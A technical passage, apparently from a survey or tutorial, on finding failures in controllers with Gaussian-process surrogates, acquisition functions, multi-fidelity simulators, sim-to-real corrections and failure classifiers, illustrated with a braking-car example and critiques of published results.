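At μ = 0.4 the correlations are 0.607 and 0.011, so the predicted margin is about −0.4 m, with a standard deviation of 7.9 m. The true margin is −16.0 m. At μ = 0.8 both correlations are 0.607, so the predicted margin is 8.4 m, with a standard deviation of 5.9 m. The true margin is 9.5 m.

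The tester can choose the next test by finding the e with the smallest lower confidence bound, m(e) − b·s(e), where b sets the weight given to uncertainty. With b = 2, the bound is lowest in the range at μ = 0.4, where it is −16.3 m, compared with −3.5 m at μ = 0.8. The tester therefore runs the third test at μ = 0.4 and finds a counterexample.

The bound at μ = 0.4 was low mainly because the nearest test was one full length scale away, not because the model had evidence that slippery roads are dangerous. Its prediction there was close to zero. If the range had included icier roads, the rule would have chosen a test further out for the same reason.

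The result also depends on the length ℓ, which the tester had to choose. With ℓ = 0.4, the same two tests give a prediction of −3.8 m at μ = 0.4, with a standard deviation of 3.9 m. The true margin is more than three standard deviations below that prediction, so the model's estimate of its own uncertainty would have been far too small.

The third result doesn't improve the model everywhere. At μ = 0.8, the prediction moves from 8.4 m to 13.2 m, further from the true 9.5 m, although the true value is still within one standard deviation. Because the lower confidence bound rule favors low margins, it now selects a road just above μ = 0.4, beside the known failure. That failure is enough for a tester who wanted one counterexample, but another test so close to it adds little for a tester who wants to know where failures begin, at about μ = 0.58.

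### Other rules for choosing a test

A rule that scores possible tests in this way is called an acquisition function. Evaluating it takes only arithmetic on the fitted model, so the tester can compare thousands of candidate tests without running a simulation.

Probability of improvement is the chance that a test would give a lower margin than the lowest one so far, y*. For falsification, it makes sense to replace y* by zero, which gives the model's probability that the test is a counterexample. Expected improvement also counts by how much the new margin would be lower:

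EI(e) = (y* − m(e))·Φ(z) + s(e)·φ(z), with z = (y* − m(e))/s(e)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian. After the first two tests of the braking car, the scores are:

| Score | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction minus two deviations | −16.3 m | −3.5 m |
| Probability of a negative margin | 52% | 8% |
| Expected improvement on 1.02 m | 3.9 m | 0.3 m |

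The scores agree here, but not always. A condition with a prediction of −0.1 m and a deviation of 0.01 m is almost certain to be a counterexample, so the probability rule would select it first. The lower confidence bound would instead select a condition in an unexplored region, where there might be a much worse failure.

Entropy search, which Shahrooei and colleagues use, chooses the test that should reveal most about where the lowest margin is. The model's beliefs about that location, e*, form a probability distribution, and its entropy H measures how spread out it is. The score of a test at e is the expected drop in entropy:

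α(e) = H(now) − expected H(after a test at e)

If four conditions are equally likely to be e*, the entropy is 2 bits. A test that would narrow them down to two, whatever its result, scores 1 bit. The most informative test may be at a condition where the controller is unlikely to fail, which makes entropy search useful when the tester can choose between several simulators.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) compared several acquisition functions on standard falsification problems. These included the lower confidence bound, a version of probability of improvement that puts more weight on failures, and Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model and tests the point where that function is lowest. On some problems, the choice of acquisition function noticeably changed the number of simulations needed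 to find a counterexample.

### Kinks, and a separate model for each requirement

The minimum and maximum in a specification put kinks in ρ(e), which are very unlikely under an RBF kernel. Ghosh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian process to the margin of each simple requirement, ρ₁(e), ρ₂(e) and so on. These margins are often smooth even where their minimum or maximum has a kink. One simulation is enough to update all the models, because the monitor can compute every simple margin from the same trajectory.

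The method represents the specification as a parse tree, with the simple requirements as leaves and a minimum or maximum at each node that joins them. It computes the lower bound lᵢ(e) = mᵢ(e) − b·sᵢ(e) for each leaf, then uses the tree to combine these bounds instead of the margins. The next test is the e with the lowest combined bound.

In the quadcopter example, the margin was the larger of a battery margin and an altitude margin. Suppose that under some e the battery model gives a range from −0.08 to −0.02 and the altitude model gives a range from −0.5 to 2.5. The larger of the two lower bounds is −0.08 and the larger of the two upper bounds is 2.5, so the margin of the whole rule lies between −0.08 and 2.5. Bounds can be combined this way for any rule built from minimums and maximums, because a minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises.

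Modeling each leaf separately doesn't remove every kink. The paper's logic contains "not", "and" and "or", but not "always", so the minimum over all time steps stays inside a leaf. Splitting up that minimum too would take a Gaussian process for every time step, of which there may be hundreds. The leaves also contain any jumps caused by the controller or by physical contacts.

### What the experiments found

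Ghosh and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a problem with one number w between 0 and 10, where the margin is the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65. The margin is lowest at w = 3.93, where the two curves cross and form a kink. It is only −0.057 there, and it is negative on just 1.6% of the range.

They ran both versions 15 times, starting each run with five random tests and then adding 50 more. With separate models for sine and cosine, the search settled on the lowest point after about 5 tests in every run. With a single model of the maximum, it took more than 35 tests and failed to settle there in 5 of the 15 runs. In one run that they plot, the true curve lies outside the single model's 95% band, and the search ends at a point with a positive margin. A tester would have missed the counterexample, and nothing in the model's output would have indicated the error.

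Two further experiments use controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One is a reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target. Six conditions vary, two each for the target's position, shifts in the arm's state and shifts in its velocity. The specification requires the arm either to reach the target or to avoid unnecessary rotation, so the margin is the larger of the two requirements' margins. Each method ran 200 tests in each of ten repetitions. Separate models consistently found more counterexamples than a single model, while random sampling found none in three of the ten repetitions. The worst failures were similar, however, with average margins of −0.128 for separate models and −0.121 for a single one.

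In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley must climb the slope on the right. The conditions are the car's starting position and speed, its maximum speed and power, and the location of the goal. The car must either reach the goal quickly or stay near its start while keeping its speed within limits. Ghosh and colleagues trained two controllers for this task with different algorithms. Using separate models found far more counterexamples than the alternatives for one controller, but the advantage was smaller for the other.

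For the controller trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, a single Gaussian process found fewer counterexamples than random sampling. The explanation given is that the model was so far from the true margin that its suggestions were worse than random choices. The worst margins don't quite fit this explanation. They average −0.54 for separate models, −0.39 for the single model and −0.044 for random sampling. Unless the last figure has a misplaced decimal point, the single model's worst failures were much more severe than those found by random sampling.

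The number of counterexamples overstates how well this kind of search performs. As in the braking car example, a search guided by the lower confidence bound tends to return to conditions near the worst known failure. Many of its counterexamples may therefore be repeats of one problem, while randomly sampled ones are more likely to differ.

### Several requirements on different scales

Separate models also help with the scale problem, in which requirements in different units mask one another. *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021) gives the example of a car that must stay below 20 mph and keep its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute. The smaller of the two margins is nearly always the speed margin, so a single model fitted to the minimum gets almost no information about the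 engine, even though every simulation also records the engine speed.

The minBO method is for specifications that join requirements with "and", which are common in practice. For example, one benchmark that Khandait and colleagues describe requires all four gaps in a line of five cars to stay above 7.5. minBO fits a Gaussian process to each requirement and calculates the expected improvement for each, relative to the lowest margin found so far for any of them. It next tests the point with the highest expected improvement across all the models. minBO is a forerunner of conjunctive Bayesian optimization (ConBO), a 2026 method for the same kind of specification.

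Mathesen and colleagues compared minBO with ordinary Bayesian optimization in 50 runs of up to 300 simulations each. On an F-16 autopilot with three requirements of very different scales, minBO found a counterexample in all 50 runs, after an average of 16 simulations. Ordinary Bayesian optimization found one in 38 runs, after an average of 24. On the automatic-transmission car, whose three requirements all limit speed, the two methods did not differ significantly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization succeeded in 49 runs and minBO in 48, both after fewer than 70 simulations on average.

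The gain on the F-16 therefore seems to come from removing the masking. Fitting three models instead of one triples the computation, which matters little when each simulation takes minutes or hours. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of tests, because the method inverts the matrix K. A Gaussian process is therefore best suited to a modest number of tests.

### Many conditions

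When many conditions vary, most candidate tests are far from every past test, so the model provides little information about them. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for one standard form of the method at about ten conditions. Several variants are meant to handle more.

Random embedding (REMBO) assumes that only a few combinations of the conditions matter. It draws a random matrix A, searches over a short list of numbers z, and calculates the full conditions as e = Az. It moves any entry of e that falls outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, so it runs too many tests at the edges of the range. The tester also has to choose the length of z, and Ramezani and colleagues see no reliable way to do this without repeated trials.

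Ghosh and colleagues tested random embedding on a braking car that starts at 3 m/s with an obstacle 5 m ahead. The 100 conditions are the car's sensor readings at 100 time steps, each placing the obstacle between 4.5 and 5.5 m away. With 250 tests per method, a Gaussian process over all 100 conditions found the most counterexamples, random embedding found fewer the more it compressed the conditions, and random sampling found the fewest.

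This result may not hold for other problems with 100 conditions. The car has a simple linear controller and linear equations of motion, so its position is an affine function of the sensor readings as long as the acceleration stays within its limits. Such a function is much easier to learn than the margin of a neural network. The difference in severity was also small, with the worst overshoot averaging 1.4 cm for the Gaussian process and 0.7 cm for random sampling.

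Trust-region Bayesian optimization (TuRBO) keeps all the conditions but fits a Gaussian process only inside a small region around the test with the lowest margin so far. The region grows if tests inside it keep finding lower margins and shrinks if they don't. This suits margins that are constant over large areas or jump between them, because a small region may contain no jump. Ramezani and colleagues found that such local models significantly improved results on the benchmarks that were hardest to falsify.

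Another variant, πBO, lets the tester state where failures are likely. It multiplies the acquisition score by the probability the tester assigned to each point, raised to the power β/n at the n-th test. Suppose β is 10 and the tester considers a corner of the range four times as likely to contain the worst failure as a point in the middle. This raises the corner's relative score by a factor of 4 at the tenth test, but only by a factor of 1.15 at the hundredth. A wrong guess therefore wastes some early tests and then loses its influence. Ramezani and colleagues found that knowledge of where failures are likely was most useful when few simulations were available.

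In an earlier comparison of optimizers for falsification, the best performer was SNOBFIT, which also builds a model from past tests. When the margin gave no direction, SNOBFIT often tried extreme values of the conditions. This inspired line-search falsification, a simpler method that searches along random lines and tries the corners without building a model. It outperformed SNOBFIT, so part of a surrogate method's success on these benchmarks may come from which conditions it happens to test rather than from what its model has learned.

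### When the bounds can show that no failure exists

Ghosh and colleagues also use their bounds to conclude that a controller is safe. If the combined lower bound is positive at its lowest point, it is positive everywhere, and the search can stop. Their theorem gives the value of b for which this conclusion is justified:

b = ΣBᵢ + 4σ·√(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣIᵢ)

Here δ is the accepted probability of error, and Iᵢ measures how much information the tests so far contain about the i-th simple margin. The theorem assumes that the noise is no more extreme than Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that each simple margin ρᵢ has a norm of at most Bᵢ. Under these assumptions, if the lowest bound is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ρ(e) is positive for every e in the range.

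The norm (in full, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm) measures how strongly a function varies compared with the variation built into the kernel. It plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant L did earlier, and the tester doesn't know an upper bound for it either. Calculating the norm would require knowing the whole function ρᵢ(e), which is what the tests are meant to find out.

Tests can only show that the norm is at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y), the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measured margins. For the braking car with the fixed rule, this lower bound is 1.5 after two tests, 2.4 after three, and 3.0 after a fourth at μ = 0.5. In a simulator without noise, b equals the norm bound, so the third test already showed that the two standard deviations used above were too few for the theorem.

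The value keeps growing because this margin has no finite norm under an RBF kernel. Every function with a finite norm under that kernel can be written as a power series that converges everywhere, but 20.39/μ becomes infinite at μ = 0. So the theorem doesn't apply to this formula with an RBF kernel, even though the formula is smooth. A kernel suited to rougher functions, such as a Matérn kernel, would give the formula a finite norm on roads with μ between 0.4 and 1.0, but a tester who doesn't know the formula can't calculate that norm.

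If the margin jumps, the conclusion can be wrong. For example, a tester might want to verify the learned controller from the previous section, which releases its brake too early on dry roads, between μ = 0.6 and μ = 1.0. The controller passed four tests from μ = 0.60 to 0.75, with margins rising from 1.0 to 7.8 m. The smallest norm that fits these results is 1.7, so b = 2 seems sufficient. With the same kernel as before, the prediction at μ = 1.0 is 11.3 m and the deviation is 5.0 m, which gives a lower bound of 1.4 m. The lower bound is smallest at μ = 0.6, where it is 1.0 m, so the procedure would stop and declare the controller verified, although it fails on every road above about μ = 0.76. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because no function that jumps has a finite norm under a continuous kernel.

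The procedure also has a practical gap, because it needs the lowest point of the combined bound over all conditions, and finding that point is a separate optimization problem. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting from many random points and moving downhill from each, but this search may miss a narrow range of conditions where the bound falls below zero.

Some other error bounds avoid the norm by assuming that the true margin is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The required b is then easy to calculate for a finite list of conditions. With 61 friction values from 0.40 to 1.00 and a total error probability of 5%, each value may have an error probability of 0.05/61, which corresponds to b = 3.15. Extending the bound to friction values between these requires a limit on how fast the margin can change, which brings back the Lipschitz constant. The calculation holds only if the kernel, including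 a and ℓ, describes the margin correctly.

The same problem arises in tuning controllers, where the stakes are higher because a wrong bound can damage a real machine. Zagorowska and colleagues build on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries new controller settings only if a Gaussian process predicts with enough confidence that they are safe. The original 2015 version required Lipschitz constants, which limited its practical use, but a 2016 version removed this requirement. Zagorowska and colleagues let the user choose b to match the desired confidence. With b = 2, the true value at a single point lies above the lower bound with a probability of 97.7% if the model is correct. Near a jump, a larger b helps little. For the controller that releases its brake, the model predicts a margin of about 8.5 m at μ = 0.77 with a standard deviation of only a few centimetres, so b would have to be well over a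 hundred before the lower bound became negative.

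## Combining cheap simulators with an accurate one

A Gaussian process can reduce the number of simulations, but it doesn't make each one faster. Engineers often have a less accurate simulator that runs much faster, or can build one by simplifying the equations of motion or leaving out the wind. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization runs some tests on the faster simulator and some on the accurate one, and fits one model to all the results. Shahrooei and colleagues applied it to learned controllers in 2022 and extended the work in 2024. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, a talk abstract by Inanlouganji, Yaghoubi and Fainekos, outlines a similar method.

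### How a cheap run informs the accurate prediction

Suppose the braking car follows the fixed 35 m rule again. The brakes work instantly in the fast simulator but need 0.2 seconds to take hold in the accurate one. At 20 m/s the car travels another 4 m in that time, so the margin in the accurate simulator is 4 m smaller on every road. A tester who knows this difference can predict that margin from a run of the fast simulator alone.

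In general, the difference has to be learned from the tests. Number the simulators from the cheapest upwards, and let ρᵢ(e) be the margin on simulator i. (In the previous section, the index numbered the requirements.) Shahrooei and colleagues link neighbouring simulators with a linear model:

ρᵢ(e) = ηᵢ·ρᵢ₋₁(e) + gapᵢ(e)

The constant ηᵢ scales the less accurate simulator's margin, and gapᵢ(e) is a separate Gaussian process that models the remaining difference. In the braking example, η is 1 and the gap is −4 m everywhere.

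The covariance between the cheap simulator's margin at e and the accurate simulator's margin at e′ is η·k(e, e′), where k is the kernel for the cheap simulator's margins. The covariance between the accurate simulator's margins at e and e′ is η²·k(e, e′) + k_gap(e, e′), where k_gap is the kernel for the gap. The prediction formulas from the previous section still apply with these entries in the table K, and each run of the cheap simulator changes the prediction for the accurate one.

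Suppose η is 1, and the prior standard deviation is 10 m for the low-fidelity simulator's margin and 3 m for the gap between the two simulators' margins. Before any test, the accurate simulator's margin has a standard deviation of √(100 + 9), or about 10.4 m. One noise-free run on the low-fidelity simulator reduces this to 3 m under the same conditions. More low-fidelity runs cannot reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty is all in the gap. The 2024 method therefore starts with overlapping tests, in which every condition tested on the accurate simulator is also tested on the low-fidelity one.

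The model assumes that one factor η applies under all conditions and that the gap is a smooth function, independent of the cheap margin. The learned controller that releases its brake below 5 m/s if the obstacle is more than 10 m away violates this assumption. At μ = 0.9 it fails in the cheap simulator because the car reaches 5 m/s with 13.8 m left, so the controller releases the brake. In the accurate simulator, the brakes take hold 4 m later, so the car reaches 5 m/s with 9.8 m left, keeps braking and stops safely.

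The low-fidelity simulator therefore gives false counterexamples on all roads between μ = 0.76 and 0.91. Between 0.58 and 0.66 it misses failures, because the car stops in time only if the brakes work instantly, as this simulator assumes. The gap between the two simulators is −4 m on these more slippery roads but jumps at 0.76 and again at 0.91, and an RBF kernel represents such jumps poorly.

Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that margins can be discontinuous and that a linear link between simulators may be too simple for complex systems. Nonlinear versions exist, but they need results from the less accurate simulators even to make a prediction, and they often assume noise-free simulations.

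### Choosing the conditions and the simulator together

Each new test now requires two choices, the conditions e and the simulator i. The method makes both at once by finding the pair with the highest value of

αᵢ(e)/λᵢ

where αᵢ(e) is the entropy-search score from the previous section, applied to the lowest margin on the accurate simulator, and λᵢ is the cost of a run on simulator i.

For example, suppose an accurate run takes 20 times as much computing time as a cheap one and is expected to provide 1 bit of information, while the best cheap run is expected to provide 0.3 bits. The accurate run would provide only 0.05 bits for the same computing time as a cheap run, so the method chooses the cheap run. As cheap runs accumulate, they provide less new information because they cannot reduce the uncertainty about the gap. Once the best cheap run is expected to provide less than 0.05 bits, the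 method switches to the accurate simulator.

The compute assumed for each simulator therefore influences the whole search. In the 2022 paper, Shahrooei and colleagues set the ratio by hand, assuming that the accurate simulator takes five times as much compute as the less accurate one. They made the less accurate simulator by adding noise to the accurate simulator's states or by rounding them to two decimal places. Neither change should make a simulation much faster, so the savings in that paper are hypothetical. Across cart-pole, mountain car and a lunar lander, the method used 10% to 24% fewer runs of the accurate simulator, which would save about 8% to 19% of the compute at a 5-to-1 ratio.

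On the lunar lander, the method also missed some of the worst failures. The lowest margin averaged −0.55 for a search on the accurate simulator alone, −0.49 for the method with the rounded simulator, and −0.36 with the noisy one. On the other two tasks, the method found slightly lower margins than searching the accurate simulator alone.

The 2024 paper measures the cost ratio instead:

cost ratio = (accurate run time / cheap run time) × similarity of the trajectories

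Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular as vectors. A simulator that runs 25 times faster than the accurate one and has a similarity of 0.8 gets a cost ratio of 20. The method thus counts a dissimilar simulator as slower than it is, although the gap between the simulators already makes its results less informative. Cosine similarity also ignores scale. If the pole swings exactly twice as far in one simulator as in the other, the similarity is 1, even though only one of the runs may violate the limit.

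### Five tasks with two or three simulators

Shahrooei and colleagues tested five controllers in 2024, all trained on the accurate simulator. They trained the cart-pole controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the lunar lander's with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and three driving controllers with deep Q-learning (DQN). The driving tasks are a highway, a merge with traffic from a ramp, and a roundabout. The tests vary between four and nine conditions, depending on the task, such as the starting positions and speeds of nearby cars.

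Some differences between the cheap and accurate simulators change how hard the task is, not just how precisely it is simulated. On cart-pole, the cheap simulator uses a push strength of 10 instead of 20, so a controller that learned with strong pushes has to balance the pole with weak ones. Its runs also last 150 steps instead of 450, so a fall at step 300 would go undetected. In the merging task, the other drivers accelerate and brake more gently in the cheap simulator.

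The highway's ratio of 14.5 is also hard to explain. Since the similarity cannot exceed 1, the accurate simulator must have taken at least 14.5 times as long as the less accurate one. But it computes only 15 steps per simulated second instead of 11, with 25 other cars instead of 23. Perhaps many runs in the less accurate simulator ended early in a crash.

Each search chose 200 tests, and the results are averages over 750 repetitions. Shahrooei and colleagues then checked which counterexamples also occurred on the accurate simulator:

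| Task | Cost ratio, accurate to cheap | Share of runs on the accurate simulator (two / three simulators) | Confirmed, cheap simulator only | Confirmed, two simulators | Confirmed, three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 20.8 | 23% / 23% | 34% | 59% | 64% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 27% / 29% | 64% | 94% | 94% |
| Highway | 14.5 | 11% / 9% | 11% | 26% | 23% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 8% / 50% | 60% | 94% | 81% |
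| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% / 14% | 19% | 66% | 74% |

Searching with the cheap simulator alone is unreliable. In the highway task, eight out of nine counterexamples it found were false. Adding the accurate simulator increased the share of real counterexamples in every task, but about three quarters of the highway counterexamples were still false.

Part of the improvement is automatic, because counterexamples from the accurate simulator always count as real. If both simulators had produced counterexamples at the same rate, and those from the cheap simulator had been as unreliable as before, 49% would have been real on cart-pole and 29% on the roundabout. The actual figures were 59% and 66%, so the linked model probably also directed runs on the cheap simulator towards conditions where the controller fails in both simulators.

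A third simulator of intermediate accuracy did not always help. In the merging task, only 13% of the counterexamples from a search on the middle simulator alone were real, compared with 60% for the least accurate simulator, even though the middle simulator's settings are closer to those of the accurate one. Testers therefore cannot assume that a simulator with more accurate settings will produce a higher share of real failures.

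### The cost of a real counterexample

In all five tasks, multi-fidelity search needed less computation per confirmed counterexample than Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator alone. The next table lists the savings reported in the paper. It also lists the average computation per run as a percentage of that for a run on the accurate simulator, calculated from each simulator's share of runs and relative computation per run.

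| Task | Average cost of a run (two / three simulators) | Printed saving per counterexample (two / three simulators) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 27% / 35% | 32.4% / 49.5% |
| Lunar lander | 43% / 53% | 65% / 69% |
| Highway | 17% / 18% | 26% / 18% |
| Merging | 44% / 83% | 2.7% / 58% |
| Roundabout | 16% / 19% | 70% / 61% |

The two figures for merging are probably in the wrong order. With three simulators, an average run used 83% as much compute as a run with the accurate simulator alone. To save 58% of the compute per counterexample, the three-simulator search would have had to find about twice as many counterexamples per run, but the paper reports that it found fewer. Swapping the two figures removes most of the conflict and agrees with the paper's discussion, which describes the compute used with three simulators as close to that of the accurate simulator alone.

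The same discussion suggests that the cart-pole figures are also swapped, but the arithmetic is inconclusive. If they were swapped, the searches with two and three simulators would have found almost the same number of counterexamples per run, whereas the paper reports more with three. On cart-pole, one search saved about a third and the other about half, but it isn't clear which was which.

Multi-fidelity search saves computing time only if the less accurate simulators run much faster than the accurate one. With the same number of runs, searching on the accurate simulator alone found more counterexamples in every task except the lunar lander, whose simulators behave similarly. On the highway task, the reported savings imply that multi-fidelity search found less than a quarter as many real counterexamples per run. The method is useful when computing time is the limit. If the accurate simulator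 is fast enough for all the planned tests, using it alone makes more sense. Better search methods on the accurate simulator can also compete, since TuRBO used less computing time per counterexample on the highway task than multi-fidelity search with three simulators.

Confirming the counterexamples also takes accurate runs, and the paper does not state whether its reported saving accounts for them. On the highway, 26% of the counterexamples from two simulators were real, so each real one came with about 2.9 false ones, each needing an accurate run to expose it. The multi-fidelity search saved 26%, so if the accurate search needs k runs per counterexample, the saving is equivalent to 0.26·k accurate runs. This exceeds 2.9 only if k is more than about 11, so if failures are more common than that, checking takes more computation than the less accurate simulator saves.

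The confirmed shares also show only how often a failure on the low-fidelity simulator was false, not how many cases passed on it but failed on the accurate one. For the braking car, these missed failures occur on roads with μ between 0.58 and 0.66. A search can find them only if the model selects some of those roads for accurate runs.

### From the best simulator to the real system

The accurate simulators in these experiments are themselves simple programs from Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. A confirmed counterexample is a failure in one of these programs, and it may not occur in a real car or robot. The programs may also miss real failures, such as those caused by spray on a sensor.

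In principle, the real system could be the most accurate level of the linear model. According to Shahrooei and colleagues, Marco and others combined simulations with physical experiments this way to tune a controller. Testing for failures is harder because running a suspected counterexample on the real system may destroy the machine or injure someone.

Recent work on robot arms uses a small number of real trials to correct the average result of many simulations. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduce a method called SureSim. It draws a random sample of test situations, simulates all of them, and repeats a random part of them on the real robot. The estimate of the real average is

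average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

The second term, which is the average gap from the linear model with η = 1, corrects the simulator's bias. Because SureSim uses only this average, it does not need to model how the gap depends on the conditions.

Badithela and colleagues had a real robot arm pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photo and recreated the scene in a simulator. Complete success scored 1, never grasping the object scored 0, and partial success scored in between.

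One controller was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. In each analysis, 60 objects had both real and simulated scores, and up to 700 more had only simulated ones. Each real score was the average of five attempts.

The simulated average on the additional objects was 0.174. On the paired objects, the real average was 0.246 and the simulated one 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Adding this correction to 0.174 gives an estimate of about 0.23. SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over a third more objects to produce an interval that narrow.

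The other controller was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that Badithela and colleagues trained further on seven objects. Here each of the 60 pairs used one object at one starting position, with about 2,100 additional simulations:

| Controller | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
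| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. The number of real trials also limits the gain. With four starting positions, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

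The last row of the table, which excludes the hardest position, matters most for falsification. The average scores were close, at 0.98 on the real robot and 0.93 in the simulator, but the correlation was about zero, so a low simulated score did not predict a low real score in the same situation. A search for failures in this simulator would probably have found situations that the real robot handles as well as any other. The evidence is limited because the real robot almost always succeeded, which left few failures to compare.

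Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulator's lighting until the controller performed as well as possible, which may also have concealed failures. This adjustment is reasonable for matching a robot that works well under real lighting, and the paired trials correct any resulting bias in the average. But a tester looking for failures would need accurate results for individual situations, which the paired trials don't correct.

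*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same paired correction to fine manipulation tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) finds that scores in a learned simulator correlate strongly with real scores on four tasks. But it compares averages over 20 starting situations per controller, and a simulator can rank controllers correctly by average score while being wrong about which situations each one fails in.

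*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that places an imaginary bet on the result of each real trial instead of pairing individual trials. Before each trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate of the average. The bet follows this prediction, and is larger when the predicted average is further from the current estimate and when the predicted variance is smaller. The new estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by the bets. After each trial, the method gives more influence to simulators that predicted the result well.

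Mahboob and colleagues tested this on a small arm that had to move a bucket 102 mm. No matching simulator existed, so they used collections of made-up probability distributions for the placement error. In sequences of 30 real trials, most collections gave a smaller error than the ordinary average, especially in the later trials. A collection of 17 distributions concentrated at low values did not help.

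The 90 sequences are weaker evidence for the method than 90 independent ones would be, because they all come from the same 119 trials. Neighbouring sequences share 29 of their 30 trials, and there are fewer than four non-overlapping sequences in the data. The value treated as the true average also comes from these 119 trials.

Both methods estimate average performance, whereas falsification tests whether the controller fails under particular conditions. If it is safe, a tester can repeat a simulated counterexample on the real system to check whether it is a false alarm. Finding real failures that the simulator misses requires real trials under conditions where the controller passed in simulation, and a tester who only repeats counterexamples never runs these. SureSim includes such trials because it chooses its real tests at random.

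## Predicting failures from the controller's own training records

The surrogates described so far are fitted to tests of the finished controller. By then, reinforcement learning has run the controller thousands of times. Training consists of separate runs, called episodes, and each one starts under new conditions e so that the controller doesn't memorise a single road or starting position. The training program can record e and whether the episode ended in failure. Recording this log requires no extra simulations, and a tester can fit a surrogate to it before running any tests.

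### A classifier instead of a margin

If the log contains only passes and failures, the surrogate is a classifier, a function that takes e and estimates the probability of failure. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes a tool, INDAGO, that uses a small neural network for this. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. For an episode that failed, the penalty is 0.11 if the network's estimate was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

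Failures become rare as the controller improves, so the network could keep its penalty low by predicting a pass almost everywhere. INDAGO therefore multiplies each episode's penalty by N/(2n), where N is the number of episodes and n is the number with the same outcome. In a log of 1,000 episodes with 30 failures, failures get a weight of 16.7 and passes get 0.52. With these weights, the output is no longer a true probability. A perfectly fitted network would return 50% for conditions where the controller fails 3% of the time. Testers can use the output to rank conditions, but not to estimate how often the controller fails.

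### What weaker versions reveal about the final one

Most failures in the log belong to earlier versions of the controller. Suppose one version of the braking car's controller stops in time only on roads with μ above 0.8, a later version above 0.7, and the final one above 0.58. The log then contains failures at μ = 0.65 that the final controller would avoid. A classifier trained on this log would misplace the failure boundary, but it would still correctly rank the most slippery roads as the most dangerous.

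In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach for controllers that rarely fail. One controller, for a simulated humanoid, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 random episodes would find no failure 99% of the time, leaving a classifier with no failures to learn from. So they trained the failure predictor on episodes from weaker versions of the controller, assuming that these fail in related ways. They then drew many random conditions and tested the controller under the ones with the highest predicted chance of failure.

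They tested this method on the humanoid and on simulated driving. It needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in one task and 3,100 times fewer in the other. DeepMind (2019) described this as finding failures in minutes instead of days.

The training log can be misleading. At the start of training, the controller acts almost at random and fails under nearly all conditions, so these failures contain little information about e. Later, it still takes random actions to explore, which may make it fail where the same network would otherwise pass. It may also learn to handle conditions under which it failed earlier.

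These errors produce false alarms, but the log can also cause the classifier to miss failures. For example, the braking controller that releases its brake too early on dry roads may have started doing so only near the end of training. Most dry-road episodes in the log would then be passes, so the classifier would rank dry roads among the safest conditions, and a search guided by it would avoid them.

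Discarding the beginning of the log helps only with the first problem. Biagiola and Tonella tried removing between 5% and 80% of the episodes on three tasks. The best classifier came from removing 50% on one task, 30% on another and 10% on the third, so there is no standard amount.

### INDAGO's search and its results

The three tasks are parking a car among parked vehicles, keeping a walking humanoid upright for 300 steps, and driving a small car along a track using camera images. The conditions are lists of 24 numbers for parking, 47 for the humanoid and 24 for driving. The humanoid's numbers are the starting positions and velocities of its joints, and the driving numbers describe twelve pieces of track. Without the first 30% of episodes, each log contained between 194 and 270 failures.

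A classifier's precision is the share of its predicted failures that are real, and its recall is the share of real failures that it predicts. If a controller fails under 20 conditions, and a classifier flags 40 conditions including 10 of those 20, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. On held-out parts of the logs, INDAGO's classifiers had a precision of 24% and a recall of 17% for parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. Biagiola and Tonella prioritized precision because false alarms misdirect the search, while the search can succeed even if the classifier misses some failures.

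INDAGO searches for conditions with a high predicted chance of failure. Its preferred version starts from a failure in the log and changes one number at a time. It calculates how strongly each number affects the classifier's output, then changes the most influential one in the direction that raises the output. Hill climbing repeats this from the best neighbour found so far, while a genetic algorithm also combines different sets of conditions. INDAGO runs only the final result of each search in the simulator.

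Each method produced 100 tests, and the table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
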